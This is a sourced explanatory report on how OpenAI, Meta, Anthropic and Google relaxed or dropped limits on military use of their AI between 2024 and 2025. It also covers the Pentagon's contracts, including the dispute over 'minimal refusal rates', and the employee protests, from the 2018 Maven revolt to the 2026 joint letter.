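# AI companies' turn to defense work in 2024–2025 and why employee protest did not stop it

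## What had AI companies promised about military work before 2024?

Between January 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, and Meta (the owner of Facebook and publisher of the Llama models) each loosened or dropped limits on military use of their technology, or took on defense work for the first time. The Pentagon signed contracts with four AI companies in the same period. Employees objected, but the companies did not restore the earlier limits.

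At the end of 2023, AI companies' limits on military work were spread across a 2014 sale agreement, a list of principles, an open pledge and several sets of rules for customers. Some covered all military work, while others covered only weapons. Anthropic had never banned military use as such. The best-known limits resulted from a staff protest at Google in 2018.

### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI. Google joined it in September 2017 on an 18-month contract, as a subcontractor to ECS Federal. Google's software picked out objects in the images for human analysts to review. A Google spokesman quoted in eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* described a pilot that applied TensorFlow, the company's open-source machine-learning software, to unclassified data for "non-offensive uses only". Internal documents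 reported in The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) suggest somewhat larger ambitions. The project team planned to begin with detection, classification and limited tracking of certain classes of objects, and was already considering "more challenging use-cases" for the military's analysts.

The Maven contract's value was in dispute from the start. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff it was worth only $9 million. In the leaked emails, a member of the defense sales team put the whole deal at $25–30 million, with $15 million going to Google over 18 months, and expected the budget to reach $250 million a year as the program grew. The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, but the email could also have meant total spending on the program. The sales team saw Maven as a step toward something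 bigger and tied it directly to JEDI, the Pentagon's planned cloud computing contract, worth $10 billion over ten years.

Google kept its work on Maven quiet. Its agreement with ECS ruled out press releases without mutual consent, and Fei-Fei Li, Google Cloud's head scientist, warned colleagues that the story would be "red meat to the media". Most employees found out in early 2018, when one of them wrote an unsanctioned post about Maven on the company's internal social network. Several senior engineers had already been objecting through internal channels, according to *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019). Management held three town halls on AI ethics and described Maven as defensive. Protest organizers made sure someone asked about Maven at every weekly all-hands meeting, and they kept a count of the people who quit over it.

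They also wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which leaked to The New York Times in April. They demanded that Google cancel Maven and that it draft, publicize and enforce a policy that neither the company nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology (IT-Online, 2018).

*Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports about 4,000 signatures in April. After the company's decision, Firstpost reported more than 4,600, along with at least 13 resignations, and Kowitt puts the eventual total at nearly 5,000. That equals roughly one-twentieth of the more than 100,000 people Google and its parent company employed a year later. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland whose work would have supported later stages of Maven, was among those who left.

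On June 1, 2018, Greene told her staff that the contract would run out in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). A celebratory email to the petition's signers added that Google would not pursue similar Defense Department contracts, according to Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018). This was a real concession but less than the signers had asked for, because Google let the contract expire instead of canceling it and Greene's division was still pursuing JEDI. The program continued, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many government customers, took over the work, according to Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

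Pichai later played down the protest's influence. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said at a conference that year, explaining that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. The two accounts may not conflict much, since senior engineers were among the first to object. Most of the activists counted the decision as a win, and it has become the usual yardstick for later protests. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, measures Google's 2026 dispute with its staff against it. (The reporter is Beatrice Nolan, not the engineer who resigned.)

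### Google's AI principles

Later in June 2018 Google answered the letter's second demand, at least in part, with a set of AI principles: a public statement of what it would and would not build. Most of the text concerns general aims such as safety and privacy. At the end comes a list of four applications that Google would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
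- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or to directly facilitate their injury
- technologies for surveillance that breaches internationally accepted norms
- technologies with a purpose that conflicts with generally accepted principles of human rights and international law

The first entry is weaker than it looks, because Google reserved the right to go ahead despite a material risk of harm if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. It also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

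So Google's promise not to build weapons was narrower than the signers' request that it never build warfare technology. The request covered Maven, but the promise might not have. An employee could argue that finding objects in drone footage directly facilitates injury. Google, which had called the work non-offensive, could reply that the work's principal purpose was analysis. Under the principles, Google would have decided which view was right.

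When Google launched its *AI Principles*, it called them "concrete standards" that would govern its business decisions, but it also promised to adapt its approach as it learned. A later copy adds "this list may evolve" to the end of the list of excluded applications. Google removed the list in February 2025.

### DeepMind's terms of sale and the weapons pledge

The oldest and broadest promise dates from January 2014, when Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind. *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Google paid $600 million and that DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis had spent much of the previous year negotiating the terms. A researcher who later resigned from Google DeepMind over a Pentagon contract recalled in Transformer, a publication about AI, that Hassabis had described one condition as barring any use of DeepMind's technology for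 military or intelligence purposes. As described, the condition had no exception for cybersecurity or healthcare. However, it covered only technology made by DeepMind, not the work of Google's own AI research organization, which created TensorFlow.

DeepMind's founders appear to have accepted less money to get these terms. Lovely writes that they turned down a Facebook offer that would have earned them twice as much, partly because Mark Zuckerberg would not accept oversight by an independent ethics board. Google accepted that oversight. 9to5Google, summarizing the 1843 profile, reports a separate contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) that DeepMind created. The board met in 2015 and never again. This account relies on Hassabis's recollection and on reporting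 about the deal, so the exact wording of the military condition and any remedy for breaking it remain uncertain.

In July 2018, a few weeks after Greene's announcement, DeepMind made a second promise, this time in public. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, released the Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge at an AI conference in Stockholm. Signatories promised that they would not develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone else in doing so. More than 160 companies and organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed by the launch (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). DeepMind signed as an organization. Its co-founders Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals, as did Jeff Dean, then Google's head of AI research (Common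 Dreams, 2018). Conn does not name Google as a signatory.

The pledge covers every way of helping to make or use these weapons, but it defines the weapons narrowly. Conn explains that a lethal autonomous weapon identifies, targets and kills a person without anyone making the final decision. That excludes drones under human control and systems that only defend against other weapons. A signatory could have worked on Maven without breaking the pledge. The signatories also presented the pledge as a stopgap. In the text that The Next Web (2018) reproduced, they call for international laws against such weapons and offer to hold themselves to a high standard because those laws do not yet exist.

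### The usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic

The companies that began selling or releasing large language models in the early 2020s addressed military work in their usage policies, the published rules for customers' use of their AI. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, compared the policies of 30 developers and found that only six, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, explicitly prohibited weapons-related content. Google was not one of the six and instead stated its limit on weapons in its AI principles.

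Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI prohibited activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) interpreted this as a blanket ban that would seemingly rule out any official use by the Defense Department. It is doubtful that OpenAI ever applied it that way. In 2023 the company would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and the outlet's review of custom ChatGPT bots suggested that US military personnel were already using the technology to speed up paperwork.

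Meta's ban was just as explicit. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, released with the model in 2023, required users to agree not to use Llama 2 for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", or for anything subject to US export rules on arms. Like OpenAI, Meta put the ban under a heading about risks of death or injury. Neither company wrote in an exception for harmless military work, though a lenient reader might have argued from the heading that the ban didn't cover an army's payroll.

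Unlike the other companies, Anthropic did not exclude armed forces as customers or military work as a category in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September. It did forbid using its products to design, market, distribute or use weapons or other systems designed to harm people. It also forbade businesses to track, target or surveil individuals covertly, and gave "battlefield management applications" as an example alongside facial recognition and predictive policing. That would have ruled out targeting and a good deal of intelligence work on particular people or groups, but it would not obviously have stopped a defense ministry from using Claude to translate documents or plan the supply of spare parts. Anthropic was stricter with the police, whom it limited to back-office tasks and a few purposes such as finding missing persons. When Anthropic later took on defense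 customers, it therefore had only specific restrictions to relax.

### Who could change a promise, and who could enforce it

These promises took four different legal forms.

| Form | Example | Who could change it | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic's rules for customers | The company, alone | The company, against its customers |
| AI principles | Google's 2018 list | The company, alone | No outside party |
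| Pledge | The 2018 weapons pledge | Each signatory could stop honoring it | Nobody, beyond damage to a reputation |
| Contract clause | The 2014 DeepMind condition | The parties, by agreement | A party to the contract, in court |

A usage policy binds the customer, not the company that wrote it. If the Pentagon had used ChatGPT to plan an airstrike in 2023, OpenAI could have closed the account, but no outsider could have used the policy to force it to. A company could also rewrite its rules whenever it liked. The changelog in a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) has ten entries for the two years to February 2023. Anthropic's *Terms of Service* (2023) allowed the company to revise the terms "in our sole discretion".

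A company's published policy also did not necessarily apply to every customer. Klyman points out that developers can negotiate looser terms with particular customers, perhaps even weapons manufacturers, and then only the two sides know what is allowed. In June 2024, Anthropic added a provision to its policy that allowed such exceptions for government customers. Outsiders also could not easily see how companies enforced their policies. Stanford researchers examined ten leading developers in 2023 and found that only three disclosed this.

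Meta's usage policy was also hard to enforce. It was part of the Llama 2 license, so anyone who broke the rules also broke a contract with Meta. But people could download Llama 2 and run it on their own machines, where Meta had no account to suspend. The courts had not yet tested use restrictions in comparable AI licenses, and Klyman notes that few people are paid to enforce them. He adds that such rules can still deter prohibited uses, because most companies are not bad actors and may follow a clear policy even if nobody enforces it. A defense contractor with cautious lawyers might well have avoided Llama 2 because of the policy's text alone.

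On paper, the contract clause was the strongest of the four, because changing a contract ordinarily takes the consent of both sides. But the DeepMind condition had an unusual weakness, because after the sale the people with the most reason to complain if Google broke it worked for Google. Lovely recounts that the founders tried to break away from Google in 2017 but stayed after it raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff.

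Employees had no formal say in these commitments. None of the published policies, principles or pledges provides for a staff vote or a duty to consult staff, and the accounts of the DeepMind agreement mention neither. An employee could sign the weapons pledge, but that committed only the person who signed. Google's staff could, though, question the company's leaders at a weekly all-hands meeting. At one in March 2018, a woman who had left a job at the Defense Department to avoid contributing to military technology asked how she could let management know that Maven was not okay. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told her that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice.

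## What did each company change between January 2024 and July 2025?

OpenAI and Google each withdrew a promise. Meta kept its written ban on military use but made an exception for the US government and close allies. The other three changes were new business: Anthropic's deal with Palantir, OpenAI's with the defense technology company Anduril, and the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies. Anthropic's deal built on an exception the company had added to its usage policy a few months earlier.

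| Date | Change | Kind of change | What the company still ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI drops "military and warfare" from its banned uses | Reversal | Developing or using weapons, harming people |
| November 4, 2024 | Meta opens Llama to US security agencies | Exception | Military use by anyone without an exemption |
| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic offers Claude to US defense and intelligence agencies | New business, after an exception in June | Designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance |
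| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril agree to work on drone defense | New business | As in January |
| February 4, 2025 | Google deletes its list of excluded applications | Reversal | Work at odds with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights |
| June 16 and July 14, 2025 | The Pentagon signs up OpenAI, then Anthropic, Google and xAI | New business | Whatever each company's own rules and contract ruled out |

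### OpenAI's usage policy, January 2024

OpenAI's new policy dropped the old ban on "military and warfare". It prohibited using the service "to harm yourself or others" and gave developing or using weapons as an example. An army could now use ChatGPT to write code or process purchase orders without breaking an explicit rule, as long as the work did not involve weapons or harm anyone.

OpenAI removed its military ban without announcing it, as part of a general rewrite of its policy. The stated purpose in the changelog was "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*. The removal was easy to miss, and Bai (2024) didn't mention it in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, a summary of the rewrite for Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms. The summary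 did cover new rules on romantic chatbots and profanity in chatbot names.

Clarity is a weak explanation, since the old wording was clearer. OpenAI soon gave a better one. It was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on tools to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, and a spokesperson quoted by Verdict said it "was not clear" whether the old rule would have allowed such work. Anna Makanju, the company's vice president of global affairs, called the old rule "essentially a blanket prohibition" at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to Tangermann in Futurism. Tangermann adds that OpenAI was also looking at ways to prevent suicide among veterans. If Makanju was right, OpenAI had apparently started working with a military agency while telling its customers that military use was forbidden.

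OpenAI's new rule left unclear which military uses it banned. Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Intercept that nobody, including the military, could use the technology to develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property. He declined to say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, thought the new wording would let OpenAI support the infrastructure behind military operations if it defined weapons development narrowly. She considered it disingenuous to separate that infrastructure from weapons, because command and control systems are part of what makes a weapon work.

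The change in wording may have had less practical effect for the Pentagon than it suggests. Several OpenAI employees later disclosed that the Pentagon had already used the company's models through Microsoft, which was licensed to sell them on its Azure cloud service. OpenAI's policies did not apply in the same way there, according to TechRadar.

### Meta's exception, November 2024

Meta's change was more public. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Llama was available to US agencies working on defense and national security, and to their contractors. He named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Some of the uses he described were mundane. Oracle was using Llama to condense aircraft maintenance documents so that technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, however, was adapting it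 to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities, which is much closer to fighting. The exception also covered similar agencies in the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to AIhub (2024).

Meta's 2025 *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* contains the same ban on military use and espionage as the Llama 2 policy, so the ban still formally applied to everyone Meta had not exempted.

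Meta did not exempt China's armed forces from the ban. Three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters reported that Chinese institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had used Llama despite the ban to develop a tool for potential military applications. Its evidence included a June paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which were part of the army's research system, according to Dawn's reprint of the report, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024).

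Reuters' report may have affected when Meta announced the exception, but it probably did not cause the decision. Lockheed Martin had already built Llama into its own AI systems, and Meta could hardly have lined up 14 partners in the three days between the report and the announcement. The report did make the old policy harder to defend, because a ban that Meta could not enforce against Chinese military researchers mostly restrained American contractors who followed the license terms.

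Clegg's own reasons were about competition. He expected a global standard for open-source AI to emerge with or without the United States, and he wanted it to be based on American models rather than Chinese ones. That would be a reason to spread Llama widely even if no military used it. For military uses, he cited logistics, tracking terrorist financing and cyber defense. He also wrote that countries using AI for national security were responsible for doing so ethically and lawfully, a judgment Meta had previously made itself by prohibiting military use.

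### Anthropic, Palantir and AWS, November 2024

On November 7, 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced that US defense and intelligence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's AI platform. Their press release, *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (Business Wire), said Claude would process large amounts of data, find patterns and trends, help review and prepare documents, and help officials make better-informed decisions when time was short. It also said officials would keep their authority to decide.

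Palantir hosted Claude in an environment accredited at Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's security standard for cloud systems that hold data classified up to secret, one step below top secret. Few companies have this accreditation. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) pointed out that firms that had already mastered the government's complex contracting requirements had a head start. Anthropic could use Palantir's. But the arrangement also made oversight harder, because a supplier can see little or nothing of how officials use its product on a classified network.

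In June 2024, before its deal with Palantir, Anthropic allowed itself to relax particular rules for selected government agencies, for example to permit lawful foreign intelligence analysis. Its bans on designing or using weapons, domestic surveillance, disinformation campaigns and malicious cyber operations still applied to those agencies. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* groups Anthropic with Meta as companies that changed their stances on military and intelligence work. The June change makes that description fair for intelligence work. But Anthropic had never refused armed forces as customers, so the Palantir deal did not break a promise to stay out of military work.

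Anthropic's stated reason at the time was close to a sales pitch. Kate Earle Jensen, its head of sales and partnerships, said the company was proud to bring "responsible AI solutions" to classified environments, where Claude would improve intelligence analysis and make departments more efficient.

### OpenAI and Anduril, December 2024

OpenAI next moved much closer to weapons on December 4, 2024, when it and Anduril announced that they would work together on defending US and allied forces against drones. OpenAI's models would train on Anduril's data about drone threats and operations, and would help operators digest urgent information and understand their surroundings. The aim was to improve how counter-drone systems "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", according to ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), a copy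 of the companies' release.

OpenAI could do this without changing its usage policy, but only by reading the policy generously. Responding to a hostile drone often means destroying it, and eleven months earlier Felix had listed both using weapons and destroying property among the things nobody could do with OpenAI's technology. The policy's ban on using the technology to "develop or use weapons" contains no exception for defense, and the companies did not explain in the release how they reconciled the work with the ban. One can argue that a system for protecting soldiers from drones is defensive and that downing an unmanned aircraft hurts no one. Many people who object to autonomous weapons would accept that argument, and the 2018 weapons pledge did not cover purely defensive systems of this sort.

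Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership would protect US military personnel and help the national security community use the technology responsibly. He also said OpenAI supported US-led efforts to make sure AI upholds democratic values. The joint release was starker, describing a race against China and the risk that the United States would lose its technological edge. OpenAI's explanation in January had been about securing open-source software.

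### Google's AI principles, February 2025

Google's list of four AI applications it would not pursue was still online on January 30, 2025, according to a news report reprinted by Jewish World Review. By February 4, Google had replaced the list with three broad commitments to bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress.

Google's *Responsible AI*, a post by Hassabis and senior vice president James Manyika, describes how the company would now choose its projects. They had to be consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and their benefits had to substantially outweigh the potential risks. Google would also consider whether a customer wanted custom research or a general-purpose product that was already widely available. Separate terms of use still banned illegal uses of its services.

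In their post, Hassabis and Manyika presented the change as an update and did not mention that Google had removed anything. When the news agency AFP asked about the missing promises, a spokesperson referred it to the same post (Fortune, 2025). Senator Ed Markey complained in a letter to Google that the post came closest to addressing the change in a line about pursuing AI responsibly, according to his office.

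The reasons in the post were that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing for leadership in it, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security. Hassabis expanded on them in interviews. "Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios (*Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI*, 2025). He said circumstances had changed, with capable models now available from many suppliers, Chinese and Western, and democratic values under threat. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons but added that some countries were building them.

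Hassabis told Perrigo (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, that the fundamental thing about Google's principles had always been weighing benefits against harms. This does not fit the 2018 text well, because that text applied the test only to the exclusion for overall harm, not to those for weapons and surveillance. The revision substantially changed the principles by extending the test to cases where Google had previously promised not to weigh benefits against harms at all.

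He said Google would concentrate its custom work on areas where it was uniquely capable, such as cyber defense and protection against biological attack, and that he considered helping there a moral duty. But Google could have done all of this under its 2018 principles, which explicitly allowed cybersecurity work with the military and did not rule out defending people against pathogens. The argument about availability is stronger, because if many companies sell similar models, Google's refusal doesn't keep the technology from anyone. But that argument applies to ordinary products, and much less to anything Google would build specially for a military.

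Perrigo also asked about the 2014 condition that DeepMind's technology would not be used for military purposes, and wrote that this pledge was "no more". By then, Google was selling services that included DeepMind's AI to the US and Israeli militaries, among others. Hassabis denied having compromised, saying that the world had become much more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments.

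### The Pentagon contracts, June and July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) awarded the first of its contracts for advanced AI to OpenAI on June 16, 2025. The next day, a CDAO official said more were coming, according to DefenseScoop. On July 14, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI for "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a series of steps on its own.

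Each contract had a ceiling of $200 million, the most the government could spend but not a sum it had promised to pay. The Pentagon would reach the full $800 million only if it used every option on all four contracts. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* pointed out that even this total was small beside the companies' other income. OpenAI alone had annualized revenue of $10 billion at the time. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists OpenAI's agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, about 1% of the ceiling. That figure probably reflects what the Pentagon had committed.

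The companies described the work in different ways. OpenAI (2025) wrote mostly about administration: getting health care to service members and their families, looking at purchasing data, and cyber defense. It added that all uses had to follow its usage policies. The Pentagon's notice of the same award mentions prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Anthropic said it would build prototypes adapted to Defense Department data and help anticipate how adversaries might use AI, because democracies needed to keep their technological lead to protect against authoritarian misuse. By then Palantir had built Claude into work on classified networks, and Anthropic was supplying national security agencies with custom models called Claude Gov. xAI had made none of the promises that the other companies were revising, and the award gave it a way into a new market. It launched "Grok for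 Government" the same day, Dawn reported.

In September 2026, The Intercept published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, that it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the article, all four companies agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended applications included logistics, intelligence, automated decision-making and "warfighting".

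The contracts also went well beyond selling software. Information was to flow in both directions:

- The companies would give the Pentagon access to their best language models, feedback on its AI strategy, and briefings on how their models performed and where the technology was heading.
- The Pentagon could give the companies test data for military tasks, briefings on operational missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI.
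- Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations as a game.
- The companies would forecast the risks of their own coming models, so that the military could avoid "strategic surprise".

Google would also brief the Pentagon on how US adversaries used AI, in classified and unclassified sessions, and lead seminars on responsible AI. The Pentagon hoped this exchange would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and "autonomous systems".

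Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, concluded that engineers were working in lockstep with the Pentagon on systems "for surveillance, targeting, and killing". The published language supports her claim of close cooperation better than her claim about what the systems are for. "Warfighting" plainly includes targeting, but "autonomous systems" could mean a cargo drone as easily as an armed one, and the government redacted the descriptions of deliverables that it added later. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected to the risk forecasts. She called it a conflict of interest for companies to report the dangers of their own products and wanted independent assessments instead.

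None of this obviously broke the companies' written rules in mid-2025. Under Google's old list, someone would have had to decide whether the principal purpose of a prototype for "warfighting" was to injure people, but Google dropped that list five months before it won the contract.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The phrase "minimal refusal rates" in the released documents caused a separate argument. It appears in P00003, a version of OpenAI's contract that expanded the 2025 agreement and provides for testing and refining "OpenAI Mission Models". The contract defines these as models that are designed for national security uses and have minimal refusal rates, meaning they would seldom turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that another document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicates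 that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon proposed it in an early draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the signed contract left it out. The Pentagon said the phrase did not appear in any active contract with the company. A Justice Department attorney representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document The Intercept had received was the signed version. The attorney withdrew that confirmation within hours, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, and said days later that the document was not final. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was labeled a draft.

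OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon wanted such models. It is less certain whether OpenAI ever accepted the wording, and the best evidence that it did is the lawyer's first answer. Khlaaf took the phrase to mean models with few or no safeguards. It could also mean something more modest, such as a model that won't refuse to summarize a report for an analyst just because the report mentions explosives. In its account of the 2026 agreement, OpenAI said it would not supply models with their guardrails off.

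The signed contract could settle the matter, but neither side gave The Intercept a complete copy. On February 27, 2026, OpenAI signed a version that extended the work to classified networks. It has the same heading on testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government blacked out everything beneath it.

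## What did employees do, and what did it achieve?

Between 2024 and 2026, employees of Google and OpenAI signed letters, held sit-ins, argued on internal forums, resigned and tried to form a union. They caused the companies some difficulty, but did not stop a military contract or get either company to restore a promise it had dropped. In one case, after customers and outside critics had joined the protest, OpenAI's chief executive promised to renegotiate parts of a Pentagon contract.

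One can judge a protest by whether it stopped a contract, changed its terms, restored a promise or harmed the company. The 2018 protest against Project Maven did well by that standard, because Google let the contract lapse and wrote its AI principles. No action in the table below stopped a contract or restored a promise. The only effects listed are changed terms and harm to the company.

| Date | Action | Main demand | Terms changed? | Cost to the company |
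|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Sit-ins at Google | Drop the Israeli cloud contract | No | Small; Google fired more than 50 people |
| May 2024 | Letter by DeepMind staff | End military access to DeepMind's AI | No | Bad publicity |
| December 2024 | Objections on OpenAI's forum | Openness about the Anduril deal | No | Bad publicity |
| February–March 2026 | Joint letter by Google and OpenAI staff; a resignation at OpenAI | Keep the two limits Anthropic insisted on | OpenAI promised to renegotiate parts of its deal | Loss of a senior employee, alongside a customer boycott |
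| February–April 2026 | Petition, proposal and letter at Google | Refuse the Pentagon's terms | No | Wariness at the Pentagon, resignations |
| 2025 to December 2026 | Union effort at DeepMind | End US and Israeli military use | Not so far | A legal process that is still open |

### Protest in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024, Google employees held sit-ins to press the company to drop Project Nimbus, a contract to supply Israel's government, including its military, with cloud computing and AI. Google kept the contract and fired more than 50 people, according to the website AI Directory's summary of reporting by The Verge. The employees who left over Maven had resigned, but this time Google dismissed people, so the protesters bore most of the harm.

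A month later, about 200 DeepMind employees, roughly 5% of the laboratory, signed a letter asking its leaders to end military customers' access to DeepMind's technology and to set up a body that would keep such customers out in future. TIME reported in August 2024 that the signers had received no meaningful response. They could still appeal to Google's list of excluded applications until Google deleted it, less than nine months after the letter.

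On December 4, 2024, the day OpenAI announced its work with Anduril on drone defense, employees asked on an internal forum how the company would prevent its technology from being used against aircraft with people in them. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker, while others supported the deal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, which draws on messages seen by The Washington Post. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive and that democratic governments needed advanced technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI regardless. Some employees answered that the United States arms authoritarian allies too. Employees mostly asked for openness, a much smaller demand than the Maven letter's, and management responded with an explanation but no new limit.

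In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff had sought to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU) after Google removed its pledge on weapons that February. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), two union supporters say that Google's work for Israel was a large part of the reason.

This effort is separate from a wider campaign that Unite and the CWU ran together at Google's British company. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* describes the wider campaign as a response to the layoffs of 2023 and to concerns about pay, reorganizations and disciplinary procedures. It had no obvious connection to military work. The two unions took a case about Google UK to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that rules on union recognition, which published its decisions in November 2025 (*CAC Outcome*, 2025).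 Six months later Google still recognized no union at DeepMind or anywhere else in its British company, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026).

### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's refusal

In a memo of January 9, 2026, the Pentagon gave its AI contractors 180 days to accept "any lawful use" terms, which let the government use a company's AI for anything the law allows. US law allows more than many people would expect. Legal experts told Nolan that agencies can legally buy data from commercial brokers and feed it to AI systems, which could in practice amount to mass surveillance of Americans.

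Anthropic was willing to keep working with the Pentagon but insisted on two limits: no mass surveillance of people in the US and no autonomous weapons without human control. The Atlantic reported that analysis of purchased data, such as phone locations, was one of the main obstacles (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until Friday, February 27, to comply. When Anthropic refused, the administration canceled the company's government contracts and designated it a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers national security. The government had previously used that label only for foreign companies, according to *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026). The Pentagon also ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months.

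Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, and the courts have so far split. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to The Next Web and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

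More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed a brief supporting Anthropic within hours of the company filing its lawsuits. They warned that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. The most senior signer was Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had also signed the 2018 weapons pledge. The employees signed as individuals, and Google did not file a brief of its own.

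### The joint letter and OpenAI's deal

Employees had already tried to stop their own companies from accepting what Anthropic was refusing. By the evening of February 26, more than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to stand together, because the Pentagon was negotiating with both companies. According to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, they wrote of the Pentagon, "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in." The organizers verified signatures but let people sign anonymously.

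Nearly 900 employees had signed by March 10. That was a large number for two weeks, but less than half of 1% of the two companies' combined workforce of around 200,000, by Axios' figures. About 5% of Google's staff eventually signed the Maven letter.

The signers' plan depended on both companies holding out, but OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Earlier that week, Altman had voiced support for Anthropic's position. OpenAI said its deal preserved the same two limits by other means. It accepted "all lawful purposes" but cited existing surveillance laws and Pentagon policies in the contract. It also planned technical safeguards, including software to screen prompts and refuse those that crossed the limits.

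Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, argued that this gave more protection than contract language alone. She said that Anthropic's models on classified networks already ran with reduced safeguards, so Anthropic relied mainly on its usage policies. Mulligan works for a competitor, but her general point is reasonable because a supplier can see little of what happens on a classified network. Safeguards inside the model would still operate there, unless the supplier has to remove them on request.

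The contract language was weaker than OpenAI suggested, at least on weapons. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out that the Pentagon can change its own policies at any time, and that the published clauses did not hold it to the current ones. He thought the surveillance clauses were more binding, but cautioned that nobody could judge the limits without seeing the rest of the contract, which OpenAI had not published. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions, publicly called the additional restrictions "window dressing".

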